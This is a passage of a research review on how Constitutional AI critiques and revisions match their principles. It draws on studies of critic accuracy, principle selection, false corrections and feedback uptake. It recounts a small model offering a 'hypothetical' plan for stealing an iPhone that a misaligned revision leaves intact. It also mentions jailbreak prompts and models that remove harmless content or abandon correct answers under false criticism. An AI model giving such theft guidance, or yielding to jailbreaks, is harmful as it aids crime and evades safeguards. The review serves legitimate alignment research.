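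Qwen is the clearest example. Its score on commonsense morality fell from 73.7% to 53.7% when it lost its refusals, and it almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions, so the format of the question seems to have mattered as much as the model's knowledge. Several of Anthropic's critique requests in CAI are close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained anything inappropriate for young children. A critic with Qwen's habit would answer no, and the critique would look as if the critic had considered the answer and approved it.

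Chacón Menke and Tan suspect that removing the refusals damaged Gemma and Qwen more than the two Llama-based models, disrupting the connection between understanding morality and applying it. This explanation fits Qwen better than Gemma, which lost only two points on commonsense morality and still had the highest score of the four, at 71.8%. The other three models were also told to act as "an ethical evaluator" when writing critiques. Gemma doesn't accept that type of instruction, and adding it to the ordinary prompt made the harm scores worse. The paper doesn't include the same test on these models with their refusals intact, so the effect of removing them can't be separated from differences in the models' ability to criticise.

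The original method differs again, because it used a helpful-only model from which Anthropic hadn't removed any refusals. Bai and colleagues did measure how well their models recognise harm when given options to choose from. On 221 earlier comparisons between two answers, models chose the more helpful, honest or harmless one well over 90% of the time, so they wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms. They also had models sort 254 conversations into harmful and ethical, and choose one of nine labels for the type of harm in another 287. They took the results as a sign that AI models could increasingly be used to identify harm.

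The nine-label test measures something close to what a critic needs to follow a specific principle, because it requires telling one kind of harm from another. But it doesn't require describing a draft accurately. Bai and colleagues found that larger models did well on these recognition tests, yet the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate, so test scores can't replace reading the critiques.

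Wording also helped Chacón Menke and Tan, who found by trial and error that their critique prompt stopped the models from flagging harmless answers when it listed the categories of harm and recommended a refusal only "if necessary". Anthropic's "strongest argument" requests instead encourage the critic to find harm. The two papers used different models and drafts, but together they suggest that the wording of the request can lead a critic to find too much harm or too little.

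### Has anyone checked critiques against their principles?

No study found so far scores whether each critique from a CAI pipeline addresses the principle drawn for it, or swaps the principle on a fixed draft and compares the resulting critiques. Such work may exist outside the research literature. Several recent papers come close, but most score the final answers rather than the critiques.

The closest work is *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a technique for applying principles while a chatbot is in use. A model was given a list of ten or twelve principles and wrote an answer, then rated that answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating fell below 3, it wrote a critique and a revision. Because the model rates each principle separately, its ratings can be compared with those of an outside judge, in this case GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI.

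Bell and colleagues report that the model's self-evaluation tended towards false positives, finding violations where the judge would not, but they don't give a rate. The judge is imperfect, and they suspect that it favours answers that mention the principles by name. Still, the judge agreed with human raters about whether an answer violated a principle 89% of the time on one list and 81% on the other, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (85% and 80%).

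The published rating prompt tells models to rate how well the answer conforms to the principles, not to make the strongest argument against it. If models still find too many faults under that wording, the requests in CAI can't be the whole explanation for overstated criticism. The models in *Reflect* had also gone through ordinary safety and instruction training, whereas the ones that overlooked harm in Chacón Menke and Tan's experiment had lost their refusals. It is reasonable to expect a helpful-only model to fall somewhere between these two groups, but neither paper tested one.

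*Reflect* also includes a possible example of a critic missing a fault. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned models on the revised answers, then put those models through the same process, and the results were sometimes worse than with an ordinary model. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention principles by name without following them, so the self-evaluation passed answers it should have flagged. This is a hypothesis, but a critic that looks for a principle's vocabulary would be easy to fool this way.

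In a later paper, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the same group (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to criticise and revise their own answers. Before training, they prompted five open models to decide whether their answers needed revision. The share of answers the models chose to revise ranged from 21% to 99%. Some of the gap may reflect differences in answer quality, since each model judged its own answers. But the range is still very wide for models working from the same kinds of principles, so it is risky to generalise about critics from any single model.

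After training, the models revised more than 90% of the time, and an AI judge usually preferred their final answers. However, the training rewarded good formatting, short output and better answers. It did not reward critiques for being accurate or addressing the right principle, so a model could earn the full reward with a poor critique and a good revision. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the written reasoning.

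Two experiments did change the principles. In one part of *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues replaced a principle of harmlessness with one of harmfulness. They scored and hand-inspected only the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critiques began to recommend harm. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025), a study of mental-health chatbots, replaced two of its four principles with vaguer ones, and the total score fell from 24.08 to 19.45. That score also measures the chatbot's output, so the vaguer principles might have lowered it by making the critiques vague or by affecting the revisions directly.

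Hugging Face released the conversations from its replication, including the critiques, for about 42,600 red-team prompts, so a direct audit could use public data. A judge who read 385 randomly chosen critiques could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that describe the draft accurately. Estimating that share to within ten points for each of the sixteen requests would take about 1,550 critiques, enough to see whether the "strongest argument" requests produce more overstatement than the others.

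Relevance would need a second score, which is awkward to assign to the free-form critiques in CAI. A critique may start with the drawn principle and then move to other faults, as the first one on shoplifting moves from crime to the welfare of poor neighbourhoods. The template in *Beyond Preferences* would make scoring easier because it requires the critic to find problems "relative to this principle" and to return a short rationale with a separate list of required changes. A judge could then count how many of the listed changes belong to the principle and how many refer to something the draft contains.

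## Does it matter which principle is drawn?

A critique can keep to its principle, and the revision can follow the critique, without making the answer safer. Naik (2024) found an example in a project for a course on AI alignment. A user asks how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. An instruction-following version of Mistral 7B with few safeguards condemns theft, but then offers a "hypothetical scenario" in which the thief finds the cameras' blind spots, creates a distraction, moves quickly and leaves. Naik then had the model criticise and revise this answer using Anthropic's pair of critique and revision requests about misogyny and gender bias.

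The model wrote that there was no direct evidence of misogyny. Because it was asked for the strongest argument available, it added that the word "distraction" might suggest using a woman to draw attention, then called that reading far-fetched. The revision keeps the distraction but replaces one of the suggested methods, talking to the staff, with an unspecified activity. It leaves the rest of the plan intact. The revision is arguably a little worse than the draft because it drops the opening condemnation of theft, though a line at the end still discourages the crime.

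Both links hold here about as well as they could. The critique looks for the fault the request names and describes the draft fairly accurately, and the revision contains no misogyny. But the pipeline would save this revision as an example of a harmless answer.

A revision can therefore be a good answer without applying the drawn principle. Suppose the model had replied to the misogyny request by refusing to discuss theft. That would be a better answer, but not because of the principle. The refusal would get a higher general harmlessness score, so in cases like this one, using that score would reward the model for ignoring its principle.

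Repeating critique and revision, as Bai and colleagues did, makes the choice of principle matter less. About three of the sixteen pairs (on insensitive remarks, on sounding like a sensitive friend, and on misogyny) mention neither crime nor harm in general. If those three never removed advice on theft and the other thirteen always did, the advice would remain in 19% of first revisions but only about 0.1% of fourth ones. Since the training data includes all four rounds, about 6% of the revisions for a prompt like this would still contain it.

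The 19% is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' observation, from reading samples, that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Their reading was informal and their prompts covered many subjects besides theft, so the conflict isn't clear-cut. Still, their observation suggests that their 52-billion-parameter model often removed harms that its principle didn't mention.

### Choosing a principle to fit the draft

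Naik proposed drawing principles that suit the draft, and called the method contextual constitutional AI. It works like this:

1. Naik read through the sixteen pairs and extracted thirteen attributes, such as "harmful", "illegal", "sexist" and "age-inappropriate". Each pair gets the attributes that match its wording.
2. The model reads a prompt and its draft answer and lists up to three attributes that the draft shows, or replies "none".
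3. A formula turns the overlap between that list and each pair's attributes into odds.
4. A program converts the odds into probabilities and draws a pair. Critique and revision then go ahead as usual.

Let $M_p$ be the set of attributes assigned to pair $p$, $C_p$ the ones among them that the model also found in the draft, and $n_a$ the number of pairs that have attribute $a$. The odds are

$$\text{odds}(p) = |C_p| \cdot \log\frac{13}{|M_p|} \cdot \max_{a \in C_p} \log\frac{16}{n_a}$$

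The first factor favours pairs that share more attributes with the draft. The second adjusts for pairs with few attributes, which have fewer chances to overlap. The third favours pairs that match on a rare attribute, so that the only pair about children can still be drawn despite the many pairs about harm.

For the iPhone answer, the model listed "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal". Naik calculates the odds for only the second pair in the table below. The other rows use the same formula with natural logarithms, with each pair's attributes taken from its wording.

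| What the pair covers | Attributes shared with the draft | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content | 3 of 4 | 4.1 |
| Harmful, unethical or socially biased content | 2 of 3 | 3.4 |
| Help with crime | 1 of 1 | 2.5 |
| Misogyny and gender bias | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The misogyny pair can no longer be drawn. But the pair about crime, whose requests mention theft by name, is less likely to be drawn than two general pairs, because it has only one attribute to match. The formula is better at excluding irrelevant principles than at finding the most specific one.

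In about 60% of cases, the model replied "none". Naik's contextual version discards these cases, while the mixed version keeps them and draws a principle at random with equal odds. A third version, called pure, always draws with equal odds, as in the original method. All three started from the same Mistral model and used the same number of prompts, 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,000 for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate preference model.

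Naik measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10. Automatic grading failed for harmlessness. Claude models missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the dangerous information, and when given more detailed instructions, they flagged safe answers. Naik instead read the replies to ten prompts, each tried with and without a jailbreak, which is text that tells the model to disregard its rules.

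| Model | Helpfulness | Safe answers, plain prompt | Safe answers, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral | 6.62 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pure, supervised only | 5.58 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Contextual, supervised only | 5.35 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixed, supervised only | 5.74 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pure, with DPO | 6.01 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Contextual, with DPO | 5.81 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
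| Mixed, with DPO | 6.15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Contextual selection came last of the three versions on helpfulness and was much weaker against the jailbreak. Naik had expected it to do well, and suspects that discarding 60% of the examples was too wasteful with so little data. That is plausible, since contextual selection was left with about 1,200 supervised examples, compared with 3,000 for the other versions. The test therefore changed the amount of training data as well as the choice of principle.

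Comparing pure with mixed is fairer because both used the full 3,000 prompts and differ only in how principles were chosen for the roughly 40% that received attributes. The mixed version scored 0.16 points higher on helpfulness before DPO and 0.14 higher after. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of around 3 points, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.3, so gaps this small could easily be noise.

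The harmlessness results can't distinguish the two, because ten safe answers out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The supervised rows have one failure each, both on the same question about wifi hacking, which Naik found hard to label. Only the jailbreak gap is big enough to take seriously, and the smaller dataset is the most likely explanation for it.

The selection step also relies on the model's judgement. If the model overlooks a harm, it replies "none", and the contextual version discards one of the drafts that most needed revising. Some of the 60% were surely harmless, since this Mistral model refuses some harmful requests, but Naik doesn't report checking how many. The project also didn't score the critiques, so its results can't show whether better-matched principles produce more relevant criticism, which was the reason for trying the contextual version.

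*SPRI* tries to avoid mismatches by writing new principles for each query, on the grounds that fixed lists are too generic to suit every input. Bell and colleagues, in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, point out that the original method trains on one randomly sampled principle at a time. Their training examples instead show the model 8 to 15 principles together, and it must identify which, if any, the draft could serve better before deciding whether to revise. They report that the resulting models beat those trained with ordinary CAI. But their models also criticise and revise while in use, which models trained with the original method don't do, so the improvement may not come from how the principles are presented.

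### The number of principles

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles that the program could draw from and scored the revisions with a preference model trained on harmlessness comparisons. The number of principles made no significant difference to the scores.

They still expected a longer list of principles to make the revisions more varied, which is useful in the reinforcement learning stage because it gives the model a wider range of behaviour to start from. It is unclear how firmly they established this. In a figure caption, they report finding that more principles improved diversity, but in the main text they say they expected this and hadn't studied it quantitatively.

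One explanation for the flat scores is that the principles overlap. Half of the sixteen pairs cover harm in general, so adding another may add nothing new. *C3AI* (2025) reports a similar result from a different list. It fine-tuned one model on 58 principles and another on 15 of them, chosen with a statistical method that groups related principles and drops redundant ones. Judged on all the principles, the model trained on 58 beat the baseline model 45.5% of the time, and the model trained on 15 did so 45.9% of the time. Dropping 43 principles therefore caused no measurable loss. However, both figures are below 50%, so neither list improved on the baseline by this measure, and it is hard to say how much benefit the longer list had to lose.

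The other explanation is a generic push towards harmlessness. On this view, a prompt about crime, a critique step and worked examples about harm are enough to make the model's answer less harmful, whatever the principle. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* provides some evidence for this. Its largest dialogue models became harmless assistants after training with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". With so little instruction, the models must have supplied most of the content themselves.

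Bell and colleagues saw something similar in critiques while preparing a comparison for *Reflect*. They ran Self-Refine, an existing technique in which a model writes feedback on its own output and then improves it. With the unmodified technique, the feedback sometimes departed from the list of principles they had supplied and instead followed values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model had probably absorbed in earlier training. They rewrote the prompts to refer to the list and changed the worked examples to emphasise what counts as following a principle. They don't report how often the problem occurred, and a helpful-only model has less harmlessness training that could influence its feedback. But the general worked examples in the original CAI method could also lead a critic away from the supplied principle.

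The flat scores are consistent with both overlap and a generic push, and they are weak evidence for either because Bai and colleagues don't explain how they chose the shorter lists. If they picked them at random from the sixteen pairs, a general pair would on average be equally likely in any round, whatever the list's length. Only the amount of repetition within a run would change. The experiment would vary the number of principles while keeping their content roughly constant, so it would reveal little about whether content matters.

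A better test would use lists of one principle each. If critique and revision make answers safer regardless of the principle, a list containing only the misogyny pair should make answers about theft nearly as safe as a list containing only the crime pair. Otherwise, the theft advice should often remain after revision with the misogyny pair, as it did in Naik's example. That example is a single exchange with a small model, and the larger model that Bai and colleagues used may well behave differently.

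### Four constitutions for a simulated doctor

Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, changed the content of the principles and measured qualities that the principles describe. They wanted to improve a chatbot's bedside manner. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a patient, a doctor, a critic, and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. The patient was either a 19-year-old man with spreading pale patches on his skin or a 45-year-old woman with rectal bleeding.

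After the first conversation, the critic wrote up to 100 words of feedback for the doctor. The doctor then had a new conversation with the patient, with instructions to take the feedback into account. The critic's guidance, which Redgate and colleagues call a constitution, came in four versions:

- **Best Practices**, a detailed checklist under six headings, from a published framework for communicating with patients
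- **Empathetic**, three guidelines on showing warmth, understanding feelings and exploring them
- **Doctor**, which tells the critic that it is giving feedback to a doctor after a conversation with a patient, and to do so as it sees fit
- **No constitution**, which only tells it to give feedback as it sees fit

The researchers recruited 215 people online to compare the final conversations in pairs. Each person answered a question on each of six aspects of communication and gave an overall preference. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a quality score for each constitution. This model uses the same formula that turns preference-model scores into predictions of which response is preferred.

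The Best Practices version did best at building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions, which Redgate and colleagues group as the emotional side of communication. The four versions showed no clear difference in gathering and providing information. Best Practices did worse than both the Doctor version and the version with no constitution at making sure patients knew how to look after their health. The Empathetic version helped only with responding to emotions. Overall preferences showed no clear pattern, and many raters disliked wordy or gushing replies even when they rated them as more empathetic.

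The Empathetic result comes closest here to a successful swap test, because a constitution about feelings improved only the handling of feelings. In the prompts printed in the paper, the critic receives the constitution but the doctor does not, so its influence had to come through the critic's written feedback.

The result for Best Practices is harder to explain, since it has whole sections on gathering and providing information, yet neither skill improved. The critic had only 100 words to cover six headings, so it may have left out the practical advice. Redgate and colleagues suggest instead that managing an exchange of information takes planning and an understanding of what the other person knows, whereas a model can imitate concern by adding sensitive phrases. They didn't score the critic's feedback, so either explanation could be right.

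On all six aspects, the raters' choices didn't distinguish the Doctor version from no constitution. Redgate and colleagues take this as support for detailed guidance, and the result fits that conclusion, but the two prompts are almost the same. The Doctor prompt adds only that the critic is addressing a doctor who has just seen a patient, which the critic could infer from the conversation. The paper describes this version as asking for the conduct of a good doctor, but the printed prompt doesn't ask for this. So the result doesn't show that a general principle is useless, because the Doctor version barely contains one.

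Each constitution also produced only one final conversation per case, eight in all. The 215 raters give a good idea of how people compare those eight, but the critic and the doctor both wrote at temperature 1, so another run could have produced a better or worse conversation from the same constitution. The error bars reflect disagreement among raters and don't include this variation. Each person made two comparisons spread over six possible pairings, so each pairing received about 70 judgements per question, and a preference weaker than roughly 60 to 40 could easily go unnoticed.

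There was no fine-tuning, and the doctor started a new conversation instead of rewriting an old one. Redgate and colleagues argue that a constitution has most of its effect in the feedback step, and that training on many examples might accumulate improvements too small to see in a single conversation.

A much larger experiment, without a critic, also found that the effect of a constitution depends on what is measured. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put one of three medical codes, or none, in the instructions of ten open models and asked them 800 questions about medical ethics. A panel of the other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on criteria for four ethical principles. Scores for promoting the patient's welfare were already close to the maximum and hardly changed. Scores for autonomy and justice had more room to rise.

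The changes often matched the text. One code, based on World Health Organization guidance, stresses autonomy and fair access. On the 400 clinical dilemmas, it raised autonomy and justice scores in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Llama-3-8B, got worse on everything, and its overall score fell from 1.57 to 1.25. With a short code built around "first, do no harm", scores for avoiding harm rose in only five models, stayed level in one and fell in four. So models can follow the content of a principle placed directly in their instructions, but whether they do varies with the model and the principle. Yang and colleagues conclude that no constitution is best for every model.

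### Ethics against style in the full pipeline

*Beyond Preferences*, whose template doesn't show the reviser the principle, reports the only experiment here that runs two different constitutions through critique, revision and fine-tuning. The researchers, two of whom also worked on *Reflect*, were studying how to derive principles from what people want, and they built two lists of ten. The first, which I'll call the grounded list, draws on people's stated values for AI and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. The second, the inferred list, comes from the preferences alone.

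The two lists differ in subject as well as origin. The grounded list includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle about impartiality and ethical standards. The inferred list is almost entirely about presentation, with principles on clear structure, detailed answers and engaging language. One of its principles favours an answer that "directly answers the user's specific request", which could work against safety.

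Both lists went through the same process. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, then criticised and revised each answer under one randomly drawn principle. The team fine-tuned a plain Mistral 7B on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to 4,000 more prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. Finally, the team trained the model on those choices with DPO.

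On standard benchmarks, the two finished models were nearly identical. They scored 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 42.3% and 42.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias. The researchers then collected each model's answers to 100 red-team prompts and labelled the themes they found. Here the models differed a great deal:

| Theme in the answer | Grounded list | Inferred list |
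|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm or redirecting the user | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
| Ethical prompting | 42% | 16% |
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

A gap of 26 percentage points in harmful suggestions is too large to attribute to chance with 100 prompts per model. The labelling is a weaker part of the evidence. Two researchers labelled a sample of 32 answers, agreed on a set of themes, and then divided up the rest. The paper doesn't mention hiding from them which model wrote each answer.

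This result is evidence against a purely generic push. With either list, the draft instructions asked for a "safe answer" and the revision instructions called for refusing unsafe requests. If only these instructions mattered, the two models should have been about equally safe. The result also fits the flat scores that Bai and colleagues found. Adding more harm principles to a list that already covers harm may change little, while replacing the harm principles with ones about style changes a lot.

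It is less clear that the critiques were responsible. In the supervised stage, the principle could reach the revision only through the critique. But GPT-4.1-mini used the principles again to judge the pairs of answers, and that stage alone could have produced the difference. A judge looking for detailed, direct answers might well choose the more harmful of two replies. *Beyond Preferences* compares only the finished models. The intermediate models must exist, since DPO started from them, and running the same 100 prompts through them would show how much of the gap was already there after critique and revision.

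## Do revisions do what the critique says?

An accurate critique affects the training data only if the revision follows it. Some revisions make the change that the critique calls for, as in the wifi exchange. Others make a different change, as when Llama 3.1 identified the harm in an answer but kept the harmful content and added warnings. A revision can also change a draft whose critique identified no problem, as when the model's critique described its answer about shoplifting as perfect and the revision reworded it anyway. Only a revision that makes the requested change completes the second link, but the final answer can look harmless in all three cases.

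### False corrections on a puzzle

Stechly and colleagues tested this link with graph colouring, a puzzle whose solutions a short program can check. The solver must colour a set of points so that no two points joined by a line, called an edge, have the same colour. The researchers generated 100 such graphs, with 10 to 17 points and about 24 edges on average, and asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to colour each one with a limited number of colours. Whenever the colouring was wrong, a program sent a message back and asked for a new colouring, up to 15 times.

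In some runs the message reported only that the colouring was wrong. In others it named the first faulty edge, or every faulty edge. In a version the researchers called "evil", the program picked a correctly coloured edge and claimed it was wrong. They counted GPT-4 as having "listened to" a message if it changed the named edge in its next colouring so that the two ends had different colours.

| What the message named | Messages | Named edges fixed in the next colouring |
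|---|---|---|
| The first faulty edge | 1,066 | 94% |
| Every faulty edge | 1,102 | 84% (at least one edge fixed after 98% of messages) |
| A correct edge, falsely called wrong | 1,083 | 94% |

GPT-4 appeared to follow false corrections as readily as real ones, and Stechly and colleagues concluded that it applied local fixes blindly. But the 94% for false corrections may be misleading, because the ends of a correct edge already have different colours. If the count required only that they still differ in the next colouring, a model that ignored the message would score 100% by repeating its answer, or about 90% by starting again, since a sample of 100 GPT-4 colourings had 240 faulty edges out of roughly 2,400. If the count also required one end to change colour, 94% is strong evidence that GPT-4 obeyed false criticism. The published definition doesn't make clear which of these the count required.

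The figure for real errors is more reliable, because a faulty edge can only become correct if the colouring changes. However, a fresh guess would also fix many of these errors.

The messages had little effect on the final results. GPT-4 solved 16% of the puzzles in one attempt and nearly 40% when the program checked its answers and asked for new ones. Listing every error made no significant difference compared with only reporting that the colouring was wrong. When GPT-4 gave fifteen separate answers with no feedback, at least one was correct for 40% of the puzzles. So GPT-4 repaired most of the edges it was told about but solved no more puzzles than it did without feedback, perhaps because recolouring a point to fix one edge can break another.

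When GPT-4 wrote the feedback itself, the success rate fell to 1%. In 40 of the 100 runs it produced a correct colouring at some point, but as the critic it never recognised one. In 39 of those runs it invented a fault and lost the correct answer in the next revision. The remaining run succeeded only because the correct colouring came on the last attempt.

This is the version closest to CAI, where one model writes the critique and the revision. A critic that always finds a fault and a reviser that always acts on it will ruin good answers. The damage in CAI is probably milder, because many rewrites of a harmless answer are still harmless, while most changes to a correct colouring make it wrong.

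### Do newer models weigh the criticism?

GPT-4 is several generations old. I found no repeat of the false-edge test on a model from 2025 or 2026, but newer experiments cover parts of it.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports the closest test. A chemistry model was shown its own first answer, without the reasoning behind it, and told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers, depending on its stage of training, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the message lowers accuracy whenever more than about a fifth of the first answers are right. Some of the changes might have happened on any second look, but the pattern is what we would expect if the model treated the message as an instruction to change its answer.

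Constant criticism had a better effect in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and o4-mini were told "incorrect" after every answer on maths tasks. Their performance dropped at first, then recovered and improved, with larger gains than under constant "correct" feedback. The paper's explanation is that negative feedback makes the models recheck their work. The setup also used majority voting over answers, which may account for part of the gain. Because the feedback was always the same, it contained no information about any particular answer, so the improvement can't show that the models used its content.

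The content of the criticism did matter in a study of mathematics and science questions. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to the correct answer, wrote a criticism of the attempt, and a filter hid the final answer if it appeared. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, reached 73.3% on 30 competition maths problems, 26.7 percentage points (eight problems) more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!". On graduate-level science questions, the gain was 10.6 points.

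The messages in the colouring experiment pointed out a broken rule, which GPT-4 could have found by rereading the puzzle. The maths criticisms could point to a faulty step and suggest how to continue, so it makes sense that they helped more. Critiques in CAI are more like the colouring messages, because they usually name a kind of harm that the revision request names again.

Even with good criticism, the models scored lower than they could have by using all of it. On the competition problems, the best still fell 15 to 25% short. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the criticism was sound but the model failed to incorporate it. Two human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of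 the time.

"Resistance" is a loaded word for this, since a model may take a criticism into account and still be unable to do the maths. Ability should matter less when the revision is meant to remove harmful content, because a model that can write a refusal can also delete shoplifting tips.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of revision by giving 19 models criticism that was always correct and complete. The tasks had requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a particular word in a particular position. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The twelve models the researchers ran on their own machines, most of them small, averaged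 39.3%.

When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama still succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often, so poor first drafts don't explain that gap. The researchers also kept a draft fixed, changed only the target length, and compared the requested change with the actual one. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged for every request, from cutting ten words to adding twenty. When models ran out of revisions without succeeding, they had repeated an earlier draft exactly in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of task.

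The best current models can therefore follow precise criticism almost perfectly, while models of the size used in open replications of CAI often can't. But a model's results on word counts are a poor guide to whether it will remove harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B was the best of the small models here, yet it was the one that kept harmful content and added warnings. The program never gave false feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would reject a bad critique.

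### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

A good reviser has to correct bad drafts and leave good ones alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the two abilities separately. Their confidence level, written $K$ here, is the probability that an answer is still right after self-correction if it was right before. Their critique score, written $C$, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If $A_1$ is the accuracy before self-correction, the accuracy afterwards is

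$$A_2 = A_1 K + (1 - A_1)\,C$$

The experiment used three follow-up prompts on Llama 3 8B, with maths word problems, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and yes-or-no questions. One prompt repeated the question. A confidence prompt told the model that its answer was "likely to be correct" and asked it to refine that answer. A critique prompt read, "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again."

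The table averages the results over the three tasks. Average accuracy before the follow-up was 65.2%. The last column comes from applying the formula to each task.

| Follow-up prompt | Right answers kept ($K$) | Wrong answers corrected ($C$) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 69.0% |
| Confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 67.2% |
| Critique | 67.8% | 48.7% | 61.5% |

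Of the three prompts, the critique prompt corrected the most wrong answers, but it was also the only one that lowered accuracy. On the maths problems, it raised the correction rate by 3 points compared with asking again and lowered the share of right answers kept by 14 points.

On yes-or-no questions, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so the two rates measure how often the model changed its answer. After the critique prompt, it changed about 62% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones. The prompt mostly made the model change its answer, with little judgement about whether that answer was wrong.

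Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model only on examples where a wrong answer is followed by the right one. On yes-or-no questions, the model then corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones, so it had learned to reverse its answers whether or not they were right. The correction rate alone would have made it look very good at revising.

The "critique prompt" doesn't ask for a written critique or point out a fault, so its rates don't transfer directly to CAI. The trade-off probably does, because CAI always asks for a revision. At the averages in the table, the critique prompt repairs as many answers as it spoils when about 60% are right beforehand, and spoils more than it repairs when that share is higher. If Bai and colleagues' reading of samples is right, most answers are already fairly harmless after the first round of CAI, so in later rounds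 asking for a revision is most likely to make answers worse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in each round the reviser repairs 80% of bad answers and spoils 5% of good ones, for instance by removing useful advice or adding a false claim. If 30% of the drafts are good, the share of good answers after each of the four rounds is about 85%, 93%, 94% and 94%. Out of every 100 answers, the reviser repairs 56 and spoils one or two in the first round, but repairs 4.9 and spoils 4.7 in the fourth. The fourth round barely changes the share of good answers, but it still changes individual answers, and the revisions from all four rounds go into the training data.

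One remedy is to let the model stop revising. A prompt in *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of refinement, tells the model to reply with a stop marker if nothing is left to improve. The rating threshold in *Reflect* serves the same purpose. In the 2022 method, the program sends the revision request even when the critique has approved the draft. The model can leave the draft unchanged only by copying it word for word, as in two of the five worked examples in its prompt.

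The choice of worked examples may matter for this too. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B four examples and varied how many showed a right answer being kept rather than a wrong one being corrected. With more examples of keeping an answer, the model kept more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones. With two of each, it behaved about as it did with no examples. A CAI replication could vary the share of examples in which the critique approves the draft and count how many good drafts survive revision.

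### Measuring uptake directly

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured whether a revision makes the requested change and what it damages elsewhere in the text. They studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each research question came with a checklist of points that a good report should cover. After the first draft, a model wrote realistic feedback, such as a request for a checklist point the draft had missed.

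The incorporation rate is the share of requested points that the revision covers fully, or, for feedback on format, the share of suggestions that a judge finds it has followed. The break rate measures damage to the rest of the report:

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{points covered less well than before}}{\text{points that the earlier draft covered at least partly}}$$

The table gives the range across five agents, including systems from OpenAI and Perplexity.

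| Feedback | Incorporation rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add or correct one point | 90.2–93.6% | 23.5–38.6% |
| Change the format | 85.5–98.5% | 14.0–27.8% |
| "Please reflect on your current report and revise it" | – | 8.5–20.5% |

The agents nearly always did what the feedback asked, but their reports usually got worse overall. After a request to add a missing point, four of the five agents covered less of the checklist on all three sets of questions. A request about one specific point hurt the reports more than an open-ended request to reflect. Neither better prompts nor a separate revision agent solved the problem.

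These reports are much longer than the answers in CAI, so revisions can damage more of their content, but the distinction still applies. For a critique about illegality, the incorporation rate would be the share of revisions that remove the illegal advice, and the break rate would be the share of sound content that they also remove, such as an explanation of why the request is harmful.

Incorporation rates also need a baseline, because a model may make the requested change without seeing the request. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted problems in answers, had models improve the answers with and without feedback about the problem, and had a judge decide whether each improved answer resolved it. A large model resolved the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without. A small model did so 77.9% of the time with feedback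 and 42.7% without.

So about nine in ten of the large model's successes might have happened anyway. With more natural feedback, the gap was wider for the large model (89% against 70%), and the small model's rates were 53% and 26%. The faults in CAI drafts are often obvious, and a model can guess many of them from the user's question alone. When a strong model removes hacking advice after a critique about privacy, the critique may have contributed very little.

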